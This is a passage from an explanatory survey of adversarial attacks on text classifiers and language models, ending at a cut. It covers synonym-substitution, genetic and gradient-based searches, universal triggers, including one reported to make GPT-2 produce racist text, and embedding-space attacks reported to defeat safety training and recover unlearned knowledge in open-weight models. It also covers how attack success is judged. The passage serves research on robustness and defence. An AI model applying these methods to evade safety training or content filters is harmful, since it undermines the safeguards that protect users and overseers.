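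BAE can also insert words, which made it more effective when Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked a BERT classifier of short film reviews. Replacing words lowered the classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, while TextFooler lowered it to 30.7%. Inserting words next to existing ones lowered it to 32.1%, and doing both at each position lowered it to 19.2%. The combined attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 97.6% to 20.2% on a dataset of questions sorted by type, but only from 97.0% to 58.5% on a test of whether a sentence is subjective.

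Jin and colleagues had reported a much stronger result for TextFooler on the same film-review dataset, where it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Each group fine-tuned its own BERT and ran the attack separately. The 19-point gap between these two tests of the same attack is larger than many reported differences between different attacks.

### Genetic search

All these black-box attacks are greedy. They settle the change to one word before moving to the next and never go back, so they can miss pairs of changes that work only together. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of altered texts at the same time.

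One attack starts with 60 copies of the text. In each copy, it picks a random word, favouring words with many synonyms, and finds its eight nearest neighbours. It uses a language model to keep the four that fit the context best, then queries the target model to find which one most raises its confidence in the wrong label.

If none of the 60 texts fools the target, the attack breeds a new generation. It picks pairs of parents at random, favoring texts that came closer to the wrong label, and builds each child by taking every word at random from one parent or the other. If one parent has "horrific acting" in place of "terrible acting" and the other has "youngsters" in place of "kids", their child can inherit both changes. The attack then replaces one more word in each child. It also keeps the best text unchanged for the next generation, and stops after 20 generations if none has succeeded.

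With these settings, each generation needs about 300 queries, and a full run needs about 6,000. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews that an LSTM with 90% clean accuracy had classified correctly, reducing its accuracy to about 3%. Repeating the replacement step greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52%. On SNLI, where the attacker could change only the hypothesis, the attack succeeded on 70% of examples against a simpler network with 83% accuracy. The hypotheses averaged nine words, which left few to change.

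Some services return only a label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) adapts genetic search to this case. The attack first replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong, and uses a genetic algorithm to improve the result. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a more recent version of genetic search, which looks for misclassified texts that stay as similar as possible to the original.

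### Optimizing a distribution over tokens

Gradient descent works in small steps, but text can only change by whole tokens. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, therefore optimized token probabilities instead. Their attack keeps a table of scores $\Theta$, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities. At the start, the original token in each row has a score of 12 or 15 and all others have 0. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%.

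The model can process a mixture of tokens because it works with embeddings. If $\pi_j$ is the weight of token $j$ at some position, the model receives the weighted average

$$e(\pi) = \sum_{j} \pi_j\, e(j)$$

If a token at (0.1, 0.4) has weight 0.7 and one at (0.5, 0.2) has weight 0.3, their weighted average is (0.22, 0.34). An average like this usually isn't the vector of any actual token, but it changes smoothly with the weights, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to $\Theta$.

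The attack has to end with real tokens, so the weights must be close to one-hot. Guo and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and divides the result by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. The noise makes each draw resemble a random choice of tokens, and lowering the temperature brings the weights closer to one-hot. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token has nearly all the weight.

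The attack minimizes the sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(e(\tilde\pi), y)\big] + \lambda_{lm}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{sim}\,\rho(x, \tilde\pi)$$

The first term, averaged over noisy draws $\tilde\pi$, is zero once some wrong label beats the correct label $y$ by a chosen margin. The second is high for text that a language model finds unlikely. The third is high for text that differs in meaning from the original $x$, measured by comparing the vectors a language model computes for each text's words. The two $\lambda$ values set the weights of these two penalties.

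After 100 gradient steps with ten draws each, the attack samples up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one the model gets wrong. In one news item, it changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and one mention of Turkey to Barcelona, which moved GPT-2's label from World to Business. Without the penalty on unlikely text, the attack produced non-words such as "accessrage".

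The sampled tokens may change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokenizer splits into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens, and they measured accuracy after retokenizing the text. Their method can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them.

With white-box access, the attack lowered the accuracy of three transformers to below 10% in most tests. The lowest accuracy was 0.1%, down from 87.6%, for the multilingual model XLM on IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews.

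Guo and colleagues also ran a black-box version of their attack. They optimized the probabilities on GPT-2, an openly available model, then tried up to 1,000 samples per text on the target model, which only had to return a label. The repeated sampling probably helped a great deal. When Jin and colleagues tested BERT once on each adversarial IMDB example that had fooled an LSTM, BERT still classified 87.9% of them correctly.

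### What the attacks cost in queries

The number of queries matters to a black-box attacker almost as much as the success rate, because a service can charge for queries, limit their number or notice someone who sends hundreds of nearly identical texts. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent before and after each attack, and the average number of queries per text. Li and colleagues reported the first three rows, and Guo and colleagues reported the rest.

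| Attack | What the attacker sees | AG News accuracy | Queries | IMDB accuracy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | confidence scores | not given → 51 | 3,495 | not given → 45.7 | 6,493 |
| TextFooler | confidence scores | 94.2 → 12.5 | 357 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | confidence scores | 94.2 → 10.6 | 213 | 90.9 → 11.4 | 454 |
| BAE | confidence scores | 95.1 → 13.0 | 419 | 93.0 → 24.0 | 592 |
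| Distribution search, prepared on GPT-2 | label only | 95.1 → 8.8 | 107 | 93.0 → 8.5 | 116 |
| Distribution search, white-box | parameters and gradients | 95.1 → 2.5 | up to 100, after optimization | 93.0 → 3.0 | up to 100, after optimization |

Genetic search needed the most queries and lowered accuracy the least. The IMDB result comes from only 50 reviews, but the pattern also holds on AG News. The attack randomly picks which words to change, so it uses many queries on words that hardly affect the prediction. It also took 2,582 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 for TextFooler and 16 for BERT-Attack.

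Ranking the words takes about one query per word, or about 215 for an average IMDB review. TextFooler then uses roughly 900 queries to test replacements, while BERT-Attack uses roughly 240. This step accounts for almost all of the difference in their query totals. BERT-Attack's candidates seem to work after fewer tries, and it changed 4.4% of the words in these reviews, compared with 6.1% for TextFooler.

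The advantage of distribution search over BERT-Attack is less certain. Guo and colleagues list the same accuracy figures and query counts for BERT-Attack that Li and colleagues had published, even though they describe a BERT with a higher clean accuracy. They probably copied the results instead of running the attack on their own target, so a difference of two or three points between the attacks is weak evidence. Distribution search's lower query count is more convincing, but it leaves out the optimization on GPT-2, which takes computing time but no queries to the target.

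Longer texts require more queries. On a collection of fake and genuine news articles averaging 885 words, TextFooler needed 4,403 queries to lower BERT's accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%, and BERT-Attack needed 1,558 to lower it to 15.5%. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a genuine article as fake, but much harder to do the reverse.

BERT was also harder to attack than older networks. TextFooler left an LSTM with 0.3% accuracy on IMDB after 666 queries, and BERT with 13.6% after 1,134. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with the same basic design as BERT but more training, kept 17.4% accuracy under the label-only attack prepared on GPT-2. These targets all date from 2018 and 2019, so the figures don't show how accurate a newer classifier would be under the same attacks.

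### Triggers that work on any input

An attacker can avoid querying the target by preparing one piece of text that works on many inputs. Wallace and colleagues called such a text a universal adversarial trigger. Their search starts by putting a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch. It then averages the gradient over the batch, scores every token in the vocabulary with the HotFlip formula, tests the highest-scoring ones and repeats. The search needs white-box access to some model, but anyone can use the finished trigger.

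The search against an LSTM sentiment classifier found "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the front of positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word lowered it to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded sentiment words, since adding "amazing" would be a trivial way to make a negative review look positive.

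On SNLI, adding "nobody" before the hypothesis lowered a model's accuracy on implied sentences from 89.5% to 0.03%. The accuracy of a third model, which was not used in the search, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. "Nobody" is also the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the SNLI data, so the models had learned a shortcut. Wallace and colleagues then used such word statistics instead of gradients to choose words. Adding "no" lowered one model's accuracy on implied sentences to 2.3%. Triggers were much less effective on contradictions, where average accuracy fell by 8 to 19 points.

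Triggers can also make a model that finds answers in a paragraph give an answer the attacker has chosen. Wallace and colleagues chose "january 2014" as the answer to every question beginning with "when" and optimized the words around it. The model gave exactly that answer to 44.0% of 713 questions. When they changed the date to "april 2015" and kept the other words the same, the model gave the new date 45.3% of the time. The surrounding words evidently made the model treat whatever they enclosed as the answer.

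They searched for a trigger on only one transformer, GPT-2, which continues a text instead of classifying it. They looked for six tokens that would make it produce racist text, and 63 of 100 samples generated with the resulting trigger contained an explicitly racist statement. They found the trigger using a version with 117 million parameters, but it worked nearly as well on one with 345 million, where 58% of samples contained such a statement. Researchers later used gradient-guided token search against chat models too.

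Most of these triggers are gibberish, which makes them easy to notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that looked natural to human readers and still fooled classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims for natural triggers, in sentiment analysis, because simple checks can detect a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes".

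## What can an attacker do by changing embeddings directly?

Guo and colleagues' distribution search runs the model on mixtures of embeddings, but it has to end with real tokens. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer doesn't need real tokens. They can look up the embeddings of a text, change them and pass the result directly to the first layer.

### Who could mount such an attack

The attacker needs a model with downloadable weights and enough hardware to run it. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) points out that consumer hardware is enough for many malicious uses, such as producing propaganda. No company sees the inputs, so nobody can limit the number of queries or notice a strange one. A user of a text-only service can't change the embeddings directly, even if the service runs an open model.

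An attacker usually changes a classifier's embeddings to raise the loss on the correct label. With a language model, the attacker more often picks an output and changes the embeddings to make it likely. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues call this a targeted attack in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024).

Schwinn and colleagues found that embedding-space attacks could defeat safety training in open-weight models and recover information the models had been trained to forget through "unlearning". They also suggested using such attacks to check whether a model still holds knowledge its developer tried to delete.

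A person who holds the weights can also retrain the model. Easley and Farquhar (2025) acknowledge in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that their defence does not stop an attacker who fine-tunes the model afterwards. Resistance to embedding-space perturbations therefore can't secure an open-weight model by itself, but it could help against attackers who can only enter text. If every text attack were equivalent to some allowed change of the embeddings, a model that resisted all those changes would also resist every text attack. Whether the allowed changes cover every text attack depends on the perturbation budget.

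### Budgets

Zhu and colleagues set one limit on the length of the perturbation for the whole text, so the attacker can spread the change evenly across the tokens or concentrate it in one. If the limit is 1 and the text has 25 tokens, the attacker can move every embedding by 0.2, since $\sqrt{25 \times 0.2^2} = 1$, or move a single embedding by 1 and leave the other 24 unchanged.

Xhonneux and colleagues give each token its own limit:

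$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every token } i$$

The attacker can then use the full amount on every token at once, but can't transfer unused budget from one token to another. The difference grows with the length of the text:

| Budget | Most that one token can move | Equal move for all of 25 tokens | Equal move for all of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the whole text | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
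| 0.2 for each token | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For 25 tokens, any perturbation within the per-token budget is also within the whole-text budget. For 100 tokens it may not be, because moving every token by 0.2 gives a total of 2.

Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on distance because they wanted to know the worst output a model could produce. They left the instruction's embeddings unchanged and added new vectors after them. A distance limit would have had little meaning anyway, since the new vectors had no original token to stay close to.

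Budgets in different papers are hard to compare because one model's embeddings may be much longer than another's. Zhu and colleagues used whole-text budgets between 0.15 and 0.6 on eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and 0.01 on the ninth. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) used a whole-text budget of 5 on an LSTM, but the larger budget doesn't by itself make the attacker stronger.

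Xhonneux and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring the budget relative to the average length of the model's embeddings. They set it at 0.05 times that length for Llama 2 and Mistral, 0.075 for Zephyr, and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses nearly the same convention for GPT-2, with limits from 0.05 to 0.10.

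The meaning of a perturbation budget can also change if training changes the embeddings. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on six tasks in turn and kept its embeddings frozen so that a perturbation would mean the same thing in every task.

Gradient search appears to work well when the budget is small. Zhu and colleagues ran PGD on RoBERTa from 100 random starting points and reached almost the same loss each time. Their budget for the whole text was 1% of the overall length of the input embeddings. In a 25-token text whose embeddings all have equal length, that is enough to move one embedding by 5% of its length. The agreement between runs suggests, but doesn't prove, that the search was finding the worst perturbation within the budget.

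### Is the embedding attacker "strictly stronger"?

Zhu and colleagues called their embedding attacker strictly stronger than one who edits text, but this is true only if the region in which the attacker may move an embedding contains the embeddings of the replacement words.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures how far apart token embeddings are in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. It defines the distance between two embeddings as the largest difference in any one of their numbers. Across the 30,522 tokens, the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is 0.106, and the closest pair is 0.030 apart. The attack budget in the paper's tests, which is the most each number can change, is 0.001 to 0.002. An attacker with this budget can't swap any token for another, because even the closest pair is at least 15 times too far apart, and a typical token is 50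 to 100 times too far from its nearest neighbor.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) measures distances in the same way for a small state-space text classifier and reports a different result. A budget of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and a version of it with a missing letter. A budget of 0.001 is enough for a few swaps between the closest synonyms, and 0.005 covers more synonyms. In BERT-tiny, 0.001 is a thirtieth of the distance needed for the smallest possible swap.

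For the relative budgets used on large language models, geometry gives a rough answer. Suppose two embeddings both have the average length, and let $c$ be their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. As a fraction of the average length, the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

For this to be at most 0.1, $c$ must be at least 0.995, and for it to be at most 0.05, $c$ must be almost 0.999. An attacker with either budget can swap two such tokens only if their embeddings are nearly identical.

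Zhu and colleagues did not report distances between RoBERTa's tokens, so their budgets are harder to judge. An attacker who used a whole budget of 0.6 on one token might reach another word, but would have nothing left to change a second. Replacing five words, each with a word at a distance of 0.5, takes a whole-text budget of $\sqrt{5 \times 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$.

Zhu and colleagues kept perturbations small to preserve the meaning of the text, and assumed that the correct label would stay the same. Raising the budget to include every useful synonym can break this assumption, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences and so have similar embeddings. A budget large enough to replace "good" with "fine" may also allow "bad", which would change the correct label. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of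 word vectors, gives some antonyms similar vectors. The paper therefore adjusts the vectors to separate antonyms before defining a word's synonyms as all words within a distance of 0.5. A classifier's own embeddings usually haven't had this adjustment.

Neither attacker is strictly stronger at the budgets measured here. The embedding attacker can change every position by amounts too small to reach another token, while the text attacker makes large changes at a few positions. In BERT-tiny, the only text that both can produce is the original. Training on embedding-space perturbations might still protect a model against altered text, but experiments with text attacks are needed to show that.

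### From vectors back to words

An attacker who has found a harmful vector might try to turn it into text by replacing it with the nearest token. If the perturbation is small, this restores the original token. For example, if no other token is within 0.030 of the original and the perturbation is at most 0.002, the perturbed vector is still much closer to the original token than to any other.

A larger perturbation may move the vector closer to a different token, but replacing the vector with that token's embedding moves it again, in a direction the attacker did not choose. Suppose the original token is at (0.1, 0.4), the only nearby alternative is at (0.5, 0.2), and the gradient is (0.8, −0.3). A step of length 0.1 along the gradient leads to about (0.19, 0.36), where the original is still the nearest token. A step of length 0.3 leads to about (0.38, 0.29), where the alternative is nearest.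 Replacing the vector with the alternative moves it by a further 0.15, half the length of the attacker's step. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so there are many more directions in which the nearest token can differ from the perturbed vector.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports this failure for vectors optimized against a reasoning model. Replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens typically returned the attack's loss to its level before optimization, and often moved the vectors farther than the attack could tolerate. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by returning to real words after every gradient step.

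Sato and colleagues instead restricted the directions in which the attacker could move. For each word in the text, they found the ten nearest words in the embedding space and computed the direction towards each:

$$d_k = \frac{w_k - w}{\|w_k - w\|_2}, \qquad r = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, d_k$$

Here $w$ is the current word's embedding, $w_k$ is a neighbour's embedding, and $r$ is the perturbation. The attacker chooses the weights $\alpha_k$ within a budget that limits their overall size. One gradient step is enough to set them, and the neighbour with the largest weight is the suggested replacement.

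In the example above, suppose there is a second neighbour at (0.1, 0.9). Based on the gradient, the loss should rise by 0.85 per unit of distance towards the first neighbour and fall by 0.30 per unit towards the second. With a budget of 0.3, the weights are 0.28 and −0.10, so the perturbation moves the embedding mostly towards the first neighbour and slightly away from the second.

Perturbations without this restriction barely pointed towards any word. When Sato and colleagues looked for the word whose direction matched best, the matches made no sense. In a test of finding grammatical errors, the best match for "practise" was a misspelling of "unfortunately". The restricted method gave "play", which was the right correction.

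Sato and colleagues made adversarial texts by finding the word with the largest perturbation and replacing it with the neighbouring word that the perturbation pointed to. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" flipped one review from negative to positive, although its meaning was the same. The method doesn't reliably preserve meaning, since in another review its replacement for "better" was "worse". They showed a few examples but did not report how often the reconstructed texts fooled the model, so the evidence that the method works as an attack is thin.

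Even the restricted perturbation usually doesn't produce the embedding of an actual word, because it combines up to ten directions and its length need not match the distance to any neighbour. The restriction makes the perturbation easier to interpret, but the attacker still has to test any text derived from it on the model.

The restriction also made little difference when the perturbations were used for training. On IMDB film reviews, the error rate was 6.08% after training with restricted perturbations and 6.12% with unrestricted ones, a difference of ten reviews in a test set of 25,000.

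### Testing a defence against a restricted attacker

Easley and Farquhar used an embedding-space attack to compare defences for large language models, including their own, which trains a model to represent a harmful request internally much like a request it would answer safely. They found that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods".

In successful attacks, the altered embeddings had almost the same lengths and directions as the originals, which left little room for a useful limit on distance through a smaller budget. The researchers instead restricted the attacker in two other ways.

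The first restriction limited how many of the numbers in each embedding the attacker could change. Gemma 2 9B, one of the models Easley and Farquhar tested, uses 3,584 numbers per token. The attacker controlled 112 of them in the most restricted test, at the same positions in every embedding, and all 3,584 in the least restricted test. The second restriction set every gradient entry smaller than 0.000002 to zero, so the attacker could not use weak gradients. They described it as essential, and it applied even when the attacker controlled every number.

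When the attacker controlled all 3,584 numbers and there were no weak gradients, the attack succeeded on 95.3% of harmful requests against the released Gemma model. It succeeded on 93.7% against circuit breakers, an earlier defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful requests, and on 49.2% against the strongest version of Easley and Farquhar's method. That version stopped more attacks when the attacker controlled all 3,584 numbers than the other defences did when the attacker controlled only 112.

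An attacker who can change only 112 of the 3,584 numbers in a token's embedding still has a lot of freedom. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 262,000 takes about 18 bits, while 112 numbers hold 1,792 bits if the model stores each number in 16 bits. But this attacker can't do everything that a text attacker can, because replacing a token generally changes all 3,584 numbers.

The limit on weak gradients is harder to defend as a model of a real attacker, because someone with the weights has no reason to discard part of the gradient. They could also get around the limit by multiplying the loss by 1,000, which makes every gradient entry 1,000 times larger without changing the gradient's direction. Easley and Farquhar compared their threshold with 0.025, a typical small difference between tokens, but a gradient is a rate of change, not a distance, so this comparison doesn't show how strict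 the limit is.

The restriction may also favour some defences over others. If one training method makes the gradients smaller, the attacker loses more of them, and the model looks safer even if harmful vectors are just as close. The 49.2% figure therefore shows that the defence makes a weakened gradient search less successful. The unrestricted attacks give the relevant result for an attacker who runs the model without these limits.

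Easley and Farquhar also ran a text attack, which is more relevant to a service that accepts only text. The attack adds 60 tokens to the request, chosen using gradients, and moves each vector to the nearest real token before every run of the model. With ten tries per request, it succeeded on 57.1% of requests against the released Gemma model and 1.5% against their strongest defence. This is a large improvement, but the result covers only one method of searching for text.

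## How do we know that an attack on text has succeeded?

In a test against BERT, TextFooler changed three words in a film review. The original praised the film-makers for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label went from positive to negative, and the attack counted as a success. But the altered review no longer reads as praise, so the negative label may well have been correct. This example is from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* by Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), one of several audits that asked people to read the altered texts.

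### What should stay the same

If a model gives altered text a new label, that label is an error only if the original one is still correct. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) found that few published attacks took this into account.

Morris and colleagues sorted the usual requirements for a successful attack into four groups and illustrated them with "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The altered text should keep the meaning, so "summer's" can't become "winter's". It should not add grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee". It should share most of its characters with the original, which rules out heavy misspelling. It should also not make a reader suspect that someone has altered it. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails this last requirement because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

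An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the label, as when "the acting was superb" becomes "the music was superb" in a positive review.

### Automatic checks

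An attack may try hundreds of candidates for a single text, and paying people to read them all would be slow and expensive. Researchers therefore use proxies for human judgment, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains.

To check meaning, a sentence encoder turns the original and the altered text into vectors $u$ and $v$, and the attack requires a minimum cosine similarity:

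$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A word-vector threshold applies the same formula to each original word and its replacement. Thresholds vary widely between attacks. TextFooler requires a similarity of at least 0.5 between words and 0.878 between sentences. BAE requires 0.936 between sentences and BERT-Attack only 0.2, and neither sets a threshold for words. PWWS, which takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, uses no similarity threshold.

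To check grammar, some researchers run a rule-based program such as LanguageTool. Others measure how predictable a language model finds the text, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A simpler measure is the number of words changed, or the minimum number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced (the Levenshtein distance). The Levenshtein distance from "good" to "bad" is three and from "good" to "great" is four, so a limit of three would allow "bad" as a replacement but not "great", which is closer in meaning.

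The motorbike review shows how a text can pass such checks. TextFooler changed only three of the review's 13 words and replaced adjectives with adjectives and a noun with a noun. Each new word also had to reach a similarity of 0.5 with the old one, a threshold evidently too low to keep "baffling" from replacing "riveting".

TextFooler's sentence check was weaker than its threshold suggests. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that the attack compares each new version of a sentence with the previous version instead of the original. The threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.878, allows each change to turn the sentence's vector by about 29 degrees, so three changes could leave it 86 degrees from the original, with a similarity of only 0.07. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with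 the original instead, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp, a collection of business reviews.

An encoder used as a check can make mistakes, and a search through many candidates may find the ones the encoder wrongly accepts. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore proposes evaluating such checks by attacking them directly.

### What readers made of the altered texts

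When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they had two people judge 100 altered sentences per task as "similar, ambiguous, or dissimilar" to the originals. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar just because few words differ. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4.

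TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those made by Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search averaged 2.70. LanguageTool found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic search's. People rarely make some of these errors, such as "can't compares". When readers were shown a mixture of real and altered film reviews, they told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

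Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but raised the similarity thresholds to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added the grammar checker LanguageTool as a filter. They chose the thresholds by asking people which changes preserved meaning. The table shows the results against BERT.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, original thresholds (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | not rated | not rated |
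| Meaning preserved, stricter thresholds (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | not rated | not rated |
| Attack success, original thresholds (%) | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Attack success, stricter thresholds (%) | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack success rate. Removing it raised the rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar checker to 5.8%.

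Some of the remaining successes are clear errors by BERT. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's label for the sentence. The stricter success rates probably underestimate BERT's weakness, though, because Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some changes these thresholds would have rejected.

Hauser and colleagues tested four attacks on BERT and had crowd workers judge 100 individual word changes from each. Five workers saw each change in a short passage and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether it preserved the meaning. A change counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). 24% of TextFooler's changes were valid, as were 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

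They called an attack valid only if all its changes were. If $q$ is the share of valid changes and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's were valid, and concluded that the rest did not preserve meaning.

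The formula treats the changes in a text as independent, which they are not. Hauser and colleagues argued that it therefore overestimates how often attacks produce valid texts, since people are less likely to accept several changes together. But their standard is stricter than requiring only that the label still hold, because a single poor synonym makes the whole text invalid.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger survey, in which 378 people read reviews of up to 50 words, some altered by one of nine attacks. Readers gave the original label to 88.8% of unaltered reviews and 71.9% of altered ones. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly below that for unaltered reviews, although readers rated how well it preserved meaning at only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. Most of TextFooler's texts had therefore lost some meaning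 but still called for the original label, so the classifier had made a real mistake, and Hauser and colleagues' 96% is not the share of cases in which BERT was right.

BAE did much worse, with readers giving its texts the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing between positive and negative. Yet BAE requires a higher sentence similarity than TextFooler or BERT-Attack. This is strong evidence that a sentence encoder alone can't establish that an altered text keeps its original label. Automatic grammar checks are also unreliable. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers who saw them beside the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

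### A benchmark filtered by people

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used human judgments to build AdvGLUE, a benchmark with 4,978 test examples for five of the GLUE tasks. They generated altered texts with automatic attacks and kept only those that fooled BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. They also dropped texts from word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, which was kept only if at least four gave it the original text's label. The benchmark also includes examples written by people or built from templates.

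On sentiment classification, this filtering lowered TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0%. No attack kept a success rate above 11% on any task. Wang and colleagues write in their summary that around 90% of the altered texts changed the meaning or misled the human annotators, but this overstates how many people rejected. The automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80%. Of the remaining texts, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. Taking the middle of each range, about 30 of every 100 successful texts reached the workers, who rejected roughly 60% of them, leaving about 12. Many of the texts that the filters removed may have been good attacks on BERT that failed to fool RoBERTa.

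The workers agreed more about the sentiment of texts altered with misspellings than of texts altered with synonyms. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement before filtering was 0.50 for TextBugger, which makes typing errors in important words, and 0.20 for TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms.

Filtering texts after an attack gives a different result from applying the same standard during the search. If a reader rejects a finished text, the attack on that input counts as a failure, even though the attacker might have found an acceptable text by continuing. Morris and colleagues applied their thresholds at every step, so their search could try other candidates when one was rejected.

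AdvGLUE lets researchers test many models on the same carefully checked texts. DeBERTa, the best model Wang and colleagues tested, scored 60.9 on AdvGLUE and 92.7 on the original GLUE. But the automatically altered texts target BERT and RoBERTa, so a newer model's score on them shows only how well those attacks transfer to it. An attacker who searched for changes that fool the newer model itself might lower its score much further.

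### Does the change have to go unnoticed?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argued that researchers were measuring the wrong things. Someone who posts abuse wants it to get past a filter and still be abusive, so it doesn't matter if readers notice an odd spelling. They can split a swear word with a space and add "peace peace peace" to the end of the post. In the same post, the word-substitution attack PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer", which made the message harder to understand.

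Chen and colleagues prioritized fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries. They treated edit distance, perplexity and grammar as secondary. They also argued that tests should give the attacker only the filter's decision, since attackers can seldom see a real filter's confidence scores.

Chen and colleagues' argument is persuasive for abusive posts but weaker for other uses, and they accepted that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) point out in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that a fake review has to convince customers and a phishing email has to look plausible to its recipient. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21.4% of the untouched ones, so many of these texts would make poor fake reviews.

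The right test of success depends on what the attacker wants from the reader. For abuse, researchers should ask people whether the message is still abusive. For a fake review, they should also ask whether it looks genuine. Tonni and colleagues collected ratings of how suspicious a text looks, because a single typo and a sentence full of strange synonyms are not equally suspicious. They trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to guide attacks towards less suspicious texts.

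### How the count affects the result

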